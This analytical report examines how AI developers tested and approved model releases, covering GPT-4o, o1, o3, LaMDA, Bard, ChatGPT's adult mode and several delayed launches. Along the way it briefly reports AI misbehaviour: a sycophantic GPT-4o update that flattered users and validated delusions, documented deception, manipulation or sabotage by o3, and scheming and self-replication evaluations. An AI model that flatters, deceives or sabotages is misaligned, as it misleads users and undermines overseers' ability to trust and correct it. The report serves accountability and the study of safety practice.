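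The accounts also disagree about whether the testers finished. The preparedness team member said they did. One of Fortune's sources said that testing was not entirely complete or verified at launch, although the team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published almost three months after the launch, describes tests throughout development and a "final sweep" before launch. It gives no dates for that sweep or for the Safety Advisory Group's review of the results.

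OpenAI did give dates for its external red-teaming, which ran from early March to late June and involved more than 100 people speaking 45 languages. In all four phases, the red-teamers tested versions of the model that produced speech, and OpenAI did not release the speech features in May, so the campaign mostly concerns a later product. Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed GPT-4o only after the text version was out, so their results could not have influenced that launch. METR ran it on 77 long tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Apollo judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

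On this evidence, OpenAI approved GPT-4o after hurried testing. OpenAI would have bypassed the advisory group if the group had not given its view before 13 May, but no source alleges that, and the warning to the group suggests that the group expected results before the launch.

### The persuasion result that came after the launch

The 2024 framework covered four kinds of danger: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical, and could deploy a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place. A high rating for persuasion would have barred GPT-4o from release until OpenAI reduced it to medium or below.

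In late September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it was too risky and had not been tested enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024). Days later Kahn and colleagues reported, from a source, that a safety researcher had found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, and had told colleagues that the true rating might be high. OpenAI replied that the medium rating was correct and that the higher scores came from a flaw in the method of the later tests. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That second argument is weak because nobody files an incident report when a chatbot slightly shifts people's political opinions.

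The system card, published between the launch and these reports, supports the medium rating. OpenAI's testers measured how far articles and chatbot conversations from GPT-4o changed readers' opinions on a few political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. Overall, the model was no more persuasive than the writers, but it was more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, this result put the text version just inside the medium range.

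The voice version scored low. In a study of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips moved opinion 78 per cent as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk to 0.8 per cent, and the effect of the clips was slightly below zero.

These figures put the text version one tier below high, so a high rating would require a much stronger effect or a different measure. That makes OpenAI's explanation believable, but the card does not confirm it. Its persuasion section doesn't report a discarded result or describe a flawed method. Nobody has published the date of the researcher's finding, so the card may reflect the finding or predate it.

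The week before the launch did not leave time to settle whether the researcher or OpenAI was right. If the researcher was right, OpenAI had released a model that its own rules barred. OpenAI's account would mean that its staff had run a persuasion test faulty enough to put the model in the wrong tier, and a fault like that could also make a score too low.

OpenAI has since largely removed mass manipulation and disinformation from its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating them as a critical risk in the April 2025 revision. The system card for o3, which OpenAI released that month, covered three dangers: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

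### What the senators asked, and what OpenAI answered

The Post's article prompted a letter from five senators, led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. According to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024), they wrote to Sam Altman on 22 July 2024, asking how OpenAI would meet its public safety commitments and whether its agreements with employees could stop them from speaking out. The Rundown AI's *Senators demand OpenAI answers* lists two further requests: that OpenAI let government agencies test its next foundation model, and that it confirm its 2023 promise to use 20 per cent of its computing power for safety research. They wanted answers by 13 August, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions*.

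Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he repeated the 20 per cent promise, to be met over several years, and said OpenAI would not enforce agreements barring current and former employees from criticising it, unless they bound both sides. He also mentioned the new Safety and Security Committee, which was then reviewing the company's processes. Altman added on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next foundation model.

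Early access for a government tester was a real concession, because it would let someone outside the company notice a rushed test. The promise about employee agreements also mattered, because almost everything known about GPT-4o's schedule comes from people who spoke anonymously, some because they feared breaching such agreements. But none of these commitments set a minimum length for testing or gave the testers a right to more time.

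*Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* quotes Altman's 2023 Senate testimony that it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements that included internal and external testing before release. OpenAI could argue that it did this with GPT-4o because its external red-teamers started work in March, even though METR and Apollo came in afterwards.

### From six months to a few days

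OpenAI's next disputed launch came four months after GPT-4o, when it released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering, on 12 September 2024. Kahn and colleagues reported that many teams under Murati thought o1 unready, and that some staff found it too inconsistent and not safe enough. According to their source, Altman pushed for a quick release, largely to impress investors during a funding round, and OpenAI overruled the objections. The source also said that staff were still refining o1 to make it more helpful and safer weeks after its release, though this work normally ends before a launch.

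OpenAI answered with a statement from two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. They said the o1 release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safeguards. Their statement carries some weight because their committee oversees this work. But they were defending a release that their own committee could have questioned, and the staff's objections were partly about quality, which the committee does not oversee.

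In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and money it spent on safety tests. Eight people, some OpenAI staff and others outside testers, told the newspaper they had recently had only days to examine new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) adds that, by these accounts, testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and less than a week with o3. One o3 tester called the change "a recipe for disaster". The sources blamed competition, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep pace with.

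Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI's main defence was that it had automated much of the testing and so could do it faster.

The evaluator METR made a similar complaint under its own name. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reported METR's statement that it had "relatively little time" to test o3 before release, and less than it had for o1. METR depends on OpenAI for access to unreleased models, so it had a reason to keep quiet. Its statement is better evidence than the anonymous ones, though it covers only METR's own share of the testing.

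The contrast between six months and less than a week probably overstates the change. Starting from GPT-4 makes the drop look largest, and its long wait before release may have had causes besides testing. During part of that wait, Microsoft was trying an early version on Bing users in India, so OpenAI's testers were not the only people using the model. The recent figures also describe how long particular people had access, and other tests may have started earlier. Still, it is hard to dispute that testing time fell, since several testers reported having less of it eleven months after OpenAI promised more time before major launches.

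Outsiders can't check the figures against the company's documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card gives the months in which red-teamers worked but not how many days staff spent on the catastrophic-risk tests. Unless each card includes that number, the public learns of a short test only when a tester complains.

### Why a short test may be good enough

Calendar time is a poor measure of how much testing was done. Evaluators can work in parallel, so ten people may do in one week what would take one person ten weeks. Automated tests can run overnight on many computers. Staff can also prepare the questions, recruit the experts and rehearse the procedure in advance, as the preparedness team did for GPT-4o, so that only the final run is left for the week before launch. But a company with fewer testers needs more days to do the same testing. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI substantially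 cut its safety workforce in the year before April 2025, when it launched and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o.

Testers can also begin before the model is finished. Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and testers can run the same tests on them. If the last checkpoint differs only slightly from the final model, most of the results carry over. OpenAI wrote in its o1 system card that red-teaming and preparedness tests used a near-final checkpoint, and that later changes were small improvements, such as better formatting, that did not require new tests.

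Testers who spoke to the Financial Times objected to this practice because the public receives a different version from the one they examined. Whether that matters depends on what changed in between. Better formatting is unlikely to make a model more dangerous, but further training in computer use or long projects might. OpenAI decides which changes count as small, under the same deadline as the tests.

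Testing time matters more when a model scores close to a threshold, as GPT-4o did on persuasion, than when it falls far short. GPT-4o solved 19 per cent of OpenAI's high-school-level hacking puzzles, none of the university-level ones and 1 per cent of the professional-level ones. It also failed all 100 trials in which OpenAI tested whether it could copy itself to new computers and keep running without help. If those trials were independent, the true success rate in that set-up was very probably below 3 per cent. Another month of identical trials would have narrowed the estimate without changing the rating.

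The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggests a less charitable explanation for short tests, that either OpenAI was reckless or its managers thought fears about current models were exaggerated. If they thought that, they would have chosen a week's testing deliberately. GPT-4o's low scores fit the second explanation, but OpenAI's promises of more time do not, since it would have been offering to lengthen tests that its managers thought unimportant.

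### What extra time buys

More time mainly helps testers find what they did not know to look for. TechBriefly's summary of the Financial Times report includes a claim that testers discovered some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only two months into their work. This is one recollection about one model and gives no details of the capabilities, but it is consistent with OpenAI treating one round of testing as a lower bound.

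Under rough assumptions, a short search could easily miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model has one such ability, and testers take 60 days on average to find it, with an equal chance of finding it on each day they are still looking. The chance that they have found it after *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which is 11 per cent after a week and 95 per cent after 180 days. If testers initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had such an ability, finding nothing in a week should lower their estimate only to 9 per cent, while finding nothing in 180 days should lower it to about half of 1 per cent.

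The 60 days is an assumption based on the GPT-4 story, and automation could shorten it a lot. But for one week of testing to match six months, automation would have to make the search about 26 times faster. Software is good at repeating tests that someone has already written, but thinking of new ones is a different job. OpenAI's defence is therefore convincing for its standard tests but much less so for open-ended red-teaming.

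Some studies also have a minimum length. In its persuasion study of the voice model, OpenAI surveyed people again a week after they had heard it to see whether the effect lasted, and no software can shorten that week. Testers also need time to check their own results, as the dispute over persuasion showed, and to retest the model after engineers change a safeguard. In GPT-4o's case, the advisory group needed time too, and the testers had warned it not to expect much time.

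More testing time would not solve every problem. METR, which had complained about its short access to o3, also wrote that testing a model's abilities before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. The same article describes documented cases of deception, manipulation or sabotage by o3, yet OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group did not rate the model as high risk in any category. A longer test would not have changed that rating if the behaviour fell outside the categories the framework covered.

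### Could the testers have refused?

An approval is evidence of a reviewer's power only if the reviewer could have decided otherwise. In principle, GPT-4o's testers could ask for more time or reject the final version in favour of the earlier one. According to Fortune, they asked for more time and Murati refused.

The fallback plan is the best argument that the review was more than a formality, because it let OpenAI reject the final version without cancelling its event. But it kept the launch date fixed whatever the tests showed, and nobody has said what result would have counted as alarming or who would have decided. The plan also depended on the testers finding a problem within the week, and a shorter test is less likely to find one. OpenAI would probably have approved the model on schedule even if it had a fault that takes two months to find.

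Fortune reported better evidence that testers could delay a launch. Before GPT-4o, Murati had sometimes delayed models when safety teams asked for more time, even when the commercial teams objected. Fortune does not name those models. The delays depended on one executive, Murati, agreeing with the safety teams, and she did not agree with them in May 2024.

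## What happened when reviewers advised against a release?

GPT-4o's testers asked OpenAI for more time, but other reviewers and advisers have told a company that a product was not ready or should not be released at all. Four such cases, at Google and OpenAI, have become public in some detail. Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from the public, and OpenAI shelved an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. But Google launched another chatbot, Bard, and OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, despite their reviewers' doubts. In all four cases the company also had commercial reasons for its decision, so the outcome alone is not enough to tell whether the objection mattered.

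### Google's refusal to release LaMDA

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube, started it as a side project called Meena, which Google described in a 2020 research paper. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer design behind most of today's language models, then joined the team. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications).

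The Meena team wanted to release its chatbot, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused on the grounds that it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. This account comes from Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. He spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose March 2023 report also ran on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. De Freitas and Shazeer later tried to build LaMDA into Google Assistant and asked for a public demonstration. Executives let the Assistant team experiment but kept the results inside the company. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise them a release, and they left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company.

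Nemade's account is fairly credible because he gave his name and worked on the project, and Google confirmed part of it. A spokesman said the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred it from wider release for various reasons over the years. He did not list the reasons, but the Journal's other sources gave one that has little to do with the AI principles. They said executives feared that a public demonstration could damage Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

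Google's fear for its reputation is hard to separate from its concern for safety. Its staff remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to voice support for Hitler, and a repeat would have been both harmful and embarrassing. But fear for the company's reputation gave Google's executives a reason to refuse a release even if the reviewers had been satisfied. A small company with no advertising business to protect could have launched after reading the same reviews.

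Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, told the Journal that Google considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference but decided against it because his claims were causing controversy inside the company. If he is right, a public-relations problem stopped that release. But his account gives him a large role in the decision, and he was in dispute with Google, which said his concerns lacked merit.

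Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, said on a podcast, "We got frustrated at Google because we couldn't launch LaMDA," according to ITPro. He said a good part of the company was sceptical of the chatbot and worried about its safety. Microsoft competes with Google, but his account matches Nemade's on the main point, that doubts about safety were common and Google kept LaMDA internal.

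The LaMDA case meets only one of the three tests for clearly crediting a sign-off with blocking or delaying a release. The chatbot was judged to fall short of Google's principles, but the case fails the other two tests because Google had never scheduled the release its developers wanted, and the reasons for refusing were mixed. The case is best described as a proposal that executives turned down, partly on safety grounds. Nobody has published the reviews or named the reviewers.

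### How Google approved Bard

After ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. According to employees, they decided that the public might forgive the faults of new AI products if Google called them "experiments". Bloomberg reported this in April 2023, drawing on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Insurance Journal reprinted the article as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

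Also in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, which upheld the AI principles. Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Engineers still had to reach 100 per cent in some categories, such as child safety. Gennai told the group that a product might not need 99 per cent on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said.

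Google also proposed a "green lane" for assessing potential harms more quickly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Victor reported in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, citing people on the team, that legal reviews of new Bard features could start and end in a day. Legal reviews are separate from safety reviews, but a company that shortens one to a day is unlikely to leave the other unchanged. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in a few areas such as biometrics and children.

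Google announced Bard, built partly on LaMDA's technology, in February 2023, the day before Microsoft's event for the new Bing. One employee who tried it called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. A message asking the company not to launch Bard drew nearly 7,000 views, and many of those who read it agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

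These complaints came from employees with no part in the approval. In March, however, two reviewers on Gennai's team objected through the proper channel, writing in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. People familiar with the process told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Those who spoke to the New York Times said she altered it, removing the reviewers' recommendation to block the release and playing down the risks, according to Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023). Deleting the recommendation, unlike overruling it, would keep later readers of the evaluation from knowing that the reviewers wanted to stop the release.

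Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders, she said, judged a limited experimental launch appropriate but required further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She also told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed.

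Her answer is compatible with the accusation. She could have added risks to the document and also removed its recommendation, and she may have thought removal was the correct procedure if reviewers weren't supposed to make recommendations. Under such a rule, a reviewer at Google could list dangers but could not formally object, and the leaders of the departments that wanted the product would weigh those dangers.

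Google replied publicly that users and commentators widely recognised that it had released Bard "conservatively, with significant caution and limits". Elizabeth Reid, a vice president in its search business, later denied at an antitrust trial that Google had rushed Bard out. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* treated her denial with open disbelief. Some employees also told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

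Bard was released with real limits, and the reviewers may deserve some credit for the guardrails, since the senior group had a list of risks in front of it when it asked for them. But the "experiment" label came from a decision that employees dated to December, three months before the evaluation. Bard therefore counts as approved over an objection, with restrictions that the objection may have helped shape. VOI's *Google And Microsoft Employees Oppose The Development* noted that Microsoft had gone ahead with Bing in much the same way, although its employees and ethics experts had raised similar concerns.

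Google may have approved LaMDA's successor after refusing LaMDA because the technology had improved, and it said it had raised LaMDA's scores for safety and accuracy over the years. But it also told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because there was now so much excitement, it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it was not perfect. Together with Gennai's remark about fairness, this is good evidence that Google also changed its standard for release, and that it did so because a competitor had launched.

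### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described its case in more detail than Google has, and against its own interest. By April 2025 it had released five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, each meant to improve its personality and helpfulness. The updates changed a model already in use, so they did not go through the full process of a new launch with a system card.

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talked to the model to get a feel for it, which they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for faults such as hallucination and deception more to track progress. Finally, the company ran a small A/B test, comparing the reactions of users who received the new version with those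 of other users.

OpenAI's April update did well on the automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. It launched the update because of the good user results, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

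OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It did not mention the testers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, acknowledged that OpenAI had to choose between the good metrics and the expert testers' subjective doubts, and that launching was "the wrong call". It also gave a likely technical cause. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and this weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

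The New York Times later reported a sharper objection from OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team found the version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway because users in the A/B tests came back more often.

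OpenAI's own account is milder. According to the Times, reviewers had identified the sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The two accounts could describe different people, since OpenAI wrote of "some expert testers" and the Times of a team. But even by OpenAI's account, people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour had doubts before the launch and were overruled. OpenAI did not name the person who decided.

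The good user results were also weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to like a model that flatters them in a short test, so such a test can't easily distinguish a better model from a more flattering one. Suppose that users would prefer the update 80 per cent of the time if it was simply better and 90 per cent of the time if it was sycophantic. If OpenAI had thought the two equally likely after hearing from its testers, a win in the A/B test should have raised its estimate that the model was sycophantic from 50 to about 53 per cent. OpenAI instead treated the win as a reason to set the doubts aside. The developer Simon Willison similarly criticised OpenAI at the time for letting its metrics overrule the vibe checks, which he called the biggest miss (Willison, 2025).

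It is unclear how much harm the update did in the few days it was live. The Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Most of that harm cannot be attributed to one update or one ignored warning, because Altman had begun receiving emails about strangely intense conversations by March 2025, before this update, and the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

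OpenAI approved the update over an objection in an ordinary review, without bypassing the review or cancelling the release. The later withdrawal does not count as an effect of the sign-off, because OpenAI acted after the release, based on what it learned from the public.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. He had not told his staff beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on wellbeing and AI.

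When OpenAI briefed the council on its plans in January 2026, all eight members objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the protections. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The council could advise but had no vote, and OpenAI had already told its members that it meant to proceed. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that OpenAI continued the work.

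OpenAI's employees also objected, worried about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. Engineers were struggling to permit erotica while reliably blocking scenes of abuse or anything involving children.

The most concrete problem was the age check. The software OpenAI used to estimate whether a user is an adult at times mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. The Decoder reports roughly 100 million underage users a week, so the software would have misjudged about 12 million of them, although not all would have looked for erotica. Even a 1 per cent error rate would have let a million through. A company can usually make such software stricter, but then more adults are shut out and have to prove their age another way or go without.

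OpenAI had planned to launch Adult Mode in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch indefinitely, saying it wanted to focus on other products and that internal concerns and technical difficulties had also played a part. It insisted that the feature was still coming. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold with no end date. Staff had questioned whether the feature fitted the company's mission, and investors thought the rewards too small for the risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, and was also turning toward productivity tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. In September 2026 a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia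 liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, still described the feature as having no launch date after repeated postponements.

This case clearly meets two of the tests, because OpenAI had planned a release and both the council and the age check produced adverse findings. It is less certain that OpenAI changed its plan because of those findings. The timing is evidence against the council's influence, since its unanimous advice in January had no immediate effect and the postponement came about two months later, with a shift in business priorities. Altman had also suggested that erotica would bring growth and revenue, so if investors had agreed with him, OpenAI might have set the objections aside again.

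Still, the evidence that safety concerns influenced the decision is stronger here than in the LaMDA case. OpenAI's stated reason for waiting, the lack of long-term research on attachment, is close to what the council had said. The investors' complaint may not have been purely commercial either, since the risks they weighed presumably included a scandal over minors, which the faulty age check made more likely. A safety finding can stop a product by making it a worse investment, even if the people who stop it don't care about safety. But if they don't, the same finding would not stop a product that was profitable enough.

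### Do objections need a number behind them?

The GPT-4o update suggests that reviewers' doubts are easier to override when no formal test covers them. Some of OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but none of them measured whether the model seemed "slightly off", as testers had said. Google's procedure treated Bard similarly. Child safety had a fixed threshold, which Gennai left at 100 per cent, but there was no comparable threshold for the two reviewers' judgement that Bard could cause harm, so senior leaders could weigh that judgement against other things.

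A limit constrains a company only if it is set before the result comes in and the people who want to launch cannot change it on their own. Google's fairness score had a target, but when the target became inconvenient, Gennai told her group to expect a lower one. In 2024, a researcher reportedly had a persuasion score for GPT-4o above OpenAI's own threshold, and the company attributed it to a faulty method. The age check had a measured error of 12 per cent, but OpenAI is not known to have set a maximum beforehand, so nobody could say that the feature had failed.

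A safety concern can stop a release without a measurement to support it when the company's default is to wait, but it rarely does when the default is to launch. Google's leaders cited general principles, not a published score, when they turned down the LaMDA team. At that time, developers had to persuade executives that a release was acceptable. By March 2023, it was Bard's reviewers who had to persuade executives that a release was unacceptable. Staff responsible for safety told Bloomberg that they had been instructed not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them.

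There is a reasonable case for demanding measurements, because experts' hunches are often wrong and a company that stopped for every one would release very little. OpenAI's testers may have disliked earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has not said how often that happened, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight a tester's unease deserves.

A tester's hunch can be a reason to spend another week testing without being a veto. In April 2025, a week's delay would have done OpenAI little harm, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of the pre-launch checks. A sycophancy test would have given managers a measurement, which they would have found harder to dismiss than the testers' impression. OpenAI began adding such a test after the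 rollback.

OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to do so on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. On paper, this allows an unmeasured objection to stop a release. The promise did not cover who would decide whether a signal was strong enough, and the managers who discounted the testers in April could do so again. OpenAI has since cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as The Irish Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but no public account describes OpenAI blocking a launch on its testers' unease alone.

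Such cases might exist without anyone outside knowing, because a doubt that leads to a quiet fix produces no leak or apology. Journalists mostly hear about objections from people who were overruled. The public record may also leave out doubts that didn't stop a release. Some of Google's ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile, and reviewers who expect to be overruled may stop putting their objections in writing.

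## Which releases were delayed for safety before 2026?

In six cases before 2026, a developer temporarily held back a model and gave safety as a reason, either at the time or afterwards. Only three of these delays pushed back a planned launch. By contrast, OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

| Model | Planned release | Actual release | Stated reason for waiting | Who decided |
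|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | None announced | 5 November 2019, 264 days after OpenAI described it | Misuse for deceptive or abusive text | OpenAI; nobody named |
| First Claude | None announced | 14 March 2023, nine to twelve months after training | Not speeding up the AI race | Chief executive, according to Time |
| GPT-4 | None announced | 14 March 2023, about seven months after training | Safety work and testing | OpenAI; nobody named |
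| Llama 2, 34 billion parameters | 18 July 2023, with the other sizes (implied) | Never released in that form | Too little time for red-teaming | Meta; nobody named |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Late June 2024, for a small group | 30 July 2024, about a month late | Refusals, user experience and server capacity | OpenAI; nobody named |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model | Week of 14 July 2025 | 5 August 2025, 18 to 22 days late | Additional safety tests | Announced by the chief executive |

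### Three waits with no date to miss

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, on 14 February 2019. It published the weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model) for only the smallest of four versions. It warned that people could use the larger ones to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It released a bigger version in May, another in August and the largest in November, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the largest version in August, so withholding it after that did very little to prevent misuse.

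Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and it had shown the model to reporters before the announcement. Publicity may explain how OpenAI presented its decision, but it does not explain nine months of staged releases, during which outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model. Unfinished work and limited computing capacity are weaker explanations still, because GPT-2 was finished and its users would run it on their own computers. However, OpenAI had never scheduled a full release, and it had predicted the danger it cited rather than found it in tests. The decision also involved no formal sign-off, since OpenAI and Microsoft set up the DSB two years later.

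Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but did not release it then. In March 2023 it explained that it had used the model for safety research instead, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI abilities. It began offering Claude once the gap between its model and other public ones had narrowed. It was worried about how competitors would respond to a release, not about a fault that reviewers had found. A 2024 Time profile of Anthropic attributed the decision to hold Claude back to Dario Amodei, its chief executive.

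Anthropic seems to have lost ground by waiting to release Claude, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took the lead in a market Anthropic might have entered first. But Anthropic was a young company with a small staff, and might not have been able to launch publicly in 2022 anyway. Crediting a safety sign-off with a delay requires a planned release, an adverse finding, and a change to the plan because of that finding. Claude's case had neither a planned release nor an adverse finding.

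GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer, and reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might affect competition between developers. They predicted that delaying another six months would reduce the pressure to race, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without that delay.

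The months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 before release also had a commercial use. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse some of them makes it safer, but also makes it a product people will pay for. While OpenAI was still testing GPT-4, Microsoft had already put versions of it into Bing. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed the model, but without an earlier planned release date or a published finding, there isn't enough evidence to say that the review delayed it.

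### The Llama 2 model that missed its launch

In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It delayed a fourth, with 34 billion, "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team", according to its technical paper. Meta gave no new date and never released the general-purpose version of that model.

Meta had kept its launch date and left out the model it had not finished testing. In May 2024, OpenAI instead kept both the date and the model, and gave GPT-4o's testers a week. Meta lost little by leaving a model out, because it still had a small, a medium and a large model to announce, and the largest attracted most of the attention.

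There may also have been an adverse finding. In Meta's human evaluations, the 34-billion-parameter chat model gave unsafe answers more often than the other three sizes. That difference may reflect a fault in its training, and Meta could have dropped the model for that reason while citing the red-teaming. The hold did not keep the underlying model from the public for long. On 24 August, 37 days after the launch, Meta released Code Llama, a set of programming models made by training Llama 2 further, including one with 34 billion parameters. The case passes the first test, probably passes the second, and passes the third only if Meta's explanation was complete.

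### A month's wait for ChatGPT's voice

OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for ChatGPT at the GPT-4o launch on 13 May 2024 and planned to give it to a small group of paying customers in late June. On 25 June it announced that it needed another month to reach its "bar to launch", and it began the trial on 30 July. It began giving the feature to most paying customers in late September.

OpenAI said it delayed GPT-4o's voice feature to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare its servers to answer millions of people in real time. Only the first is a safety reason, and it means the model's refusals were not yet good enough. OpenAI later reported in the GPT-4o system card that, in rare cases during testing, the model had begun imitating the user's own voice. OpenAI restricted the feature to preset voices and added a classifier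 to cut off any other voice.

These findings and safeguards are real, and the last phase of outside red-teaming on the speech model ended in late June, about when the trial was due to start. The voice mode therefore passes the first two tests more clearly than any other case here. It is unclear whether it passes the third, because OpenAI did not say how long the safety work would have taken by itself, and that work added nothing to the delay if the servers also needed the whole month.

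### How OpenAI's open-weight model slipped from June to August

OpenAI's open-weight model is the best documented of the six cases, partly because the company published its tests and partly because one outside reviewer wrote its own account. On 31 March 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 within the year, according to ActuIA. OpenAI had a competitive motive. Two months earlier, after the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with its open models, Altman had conceded that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025).

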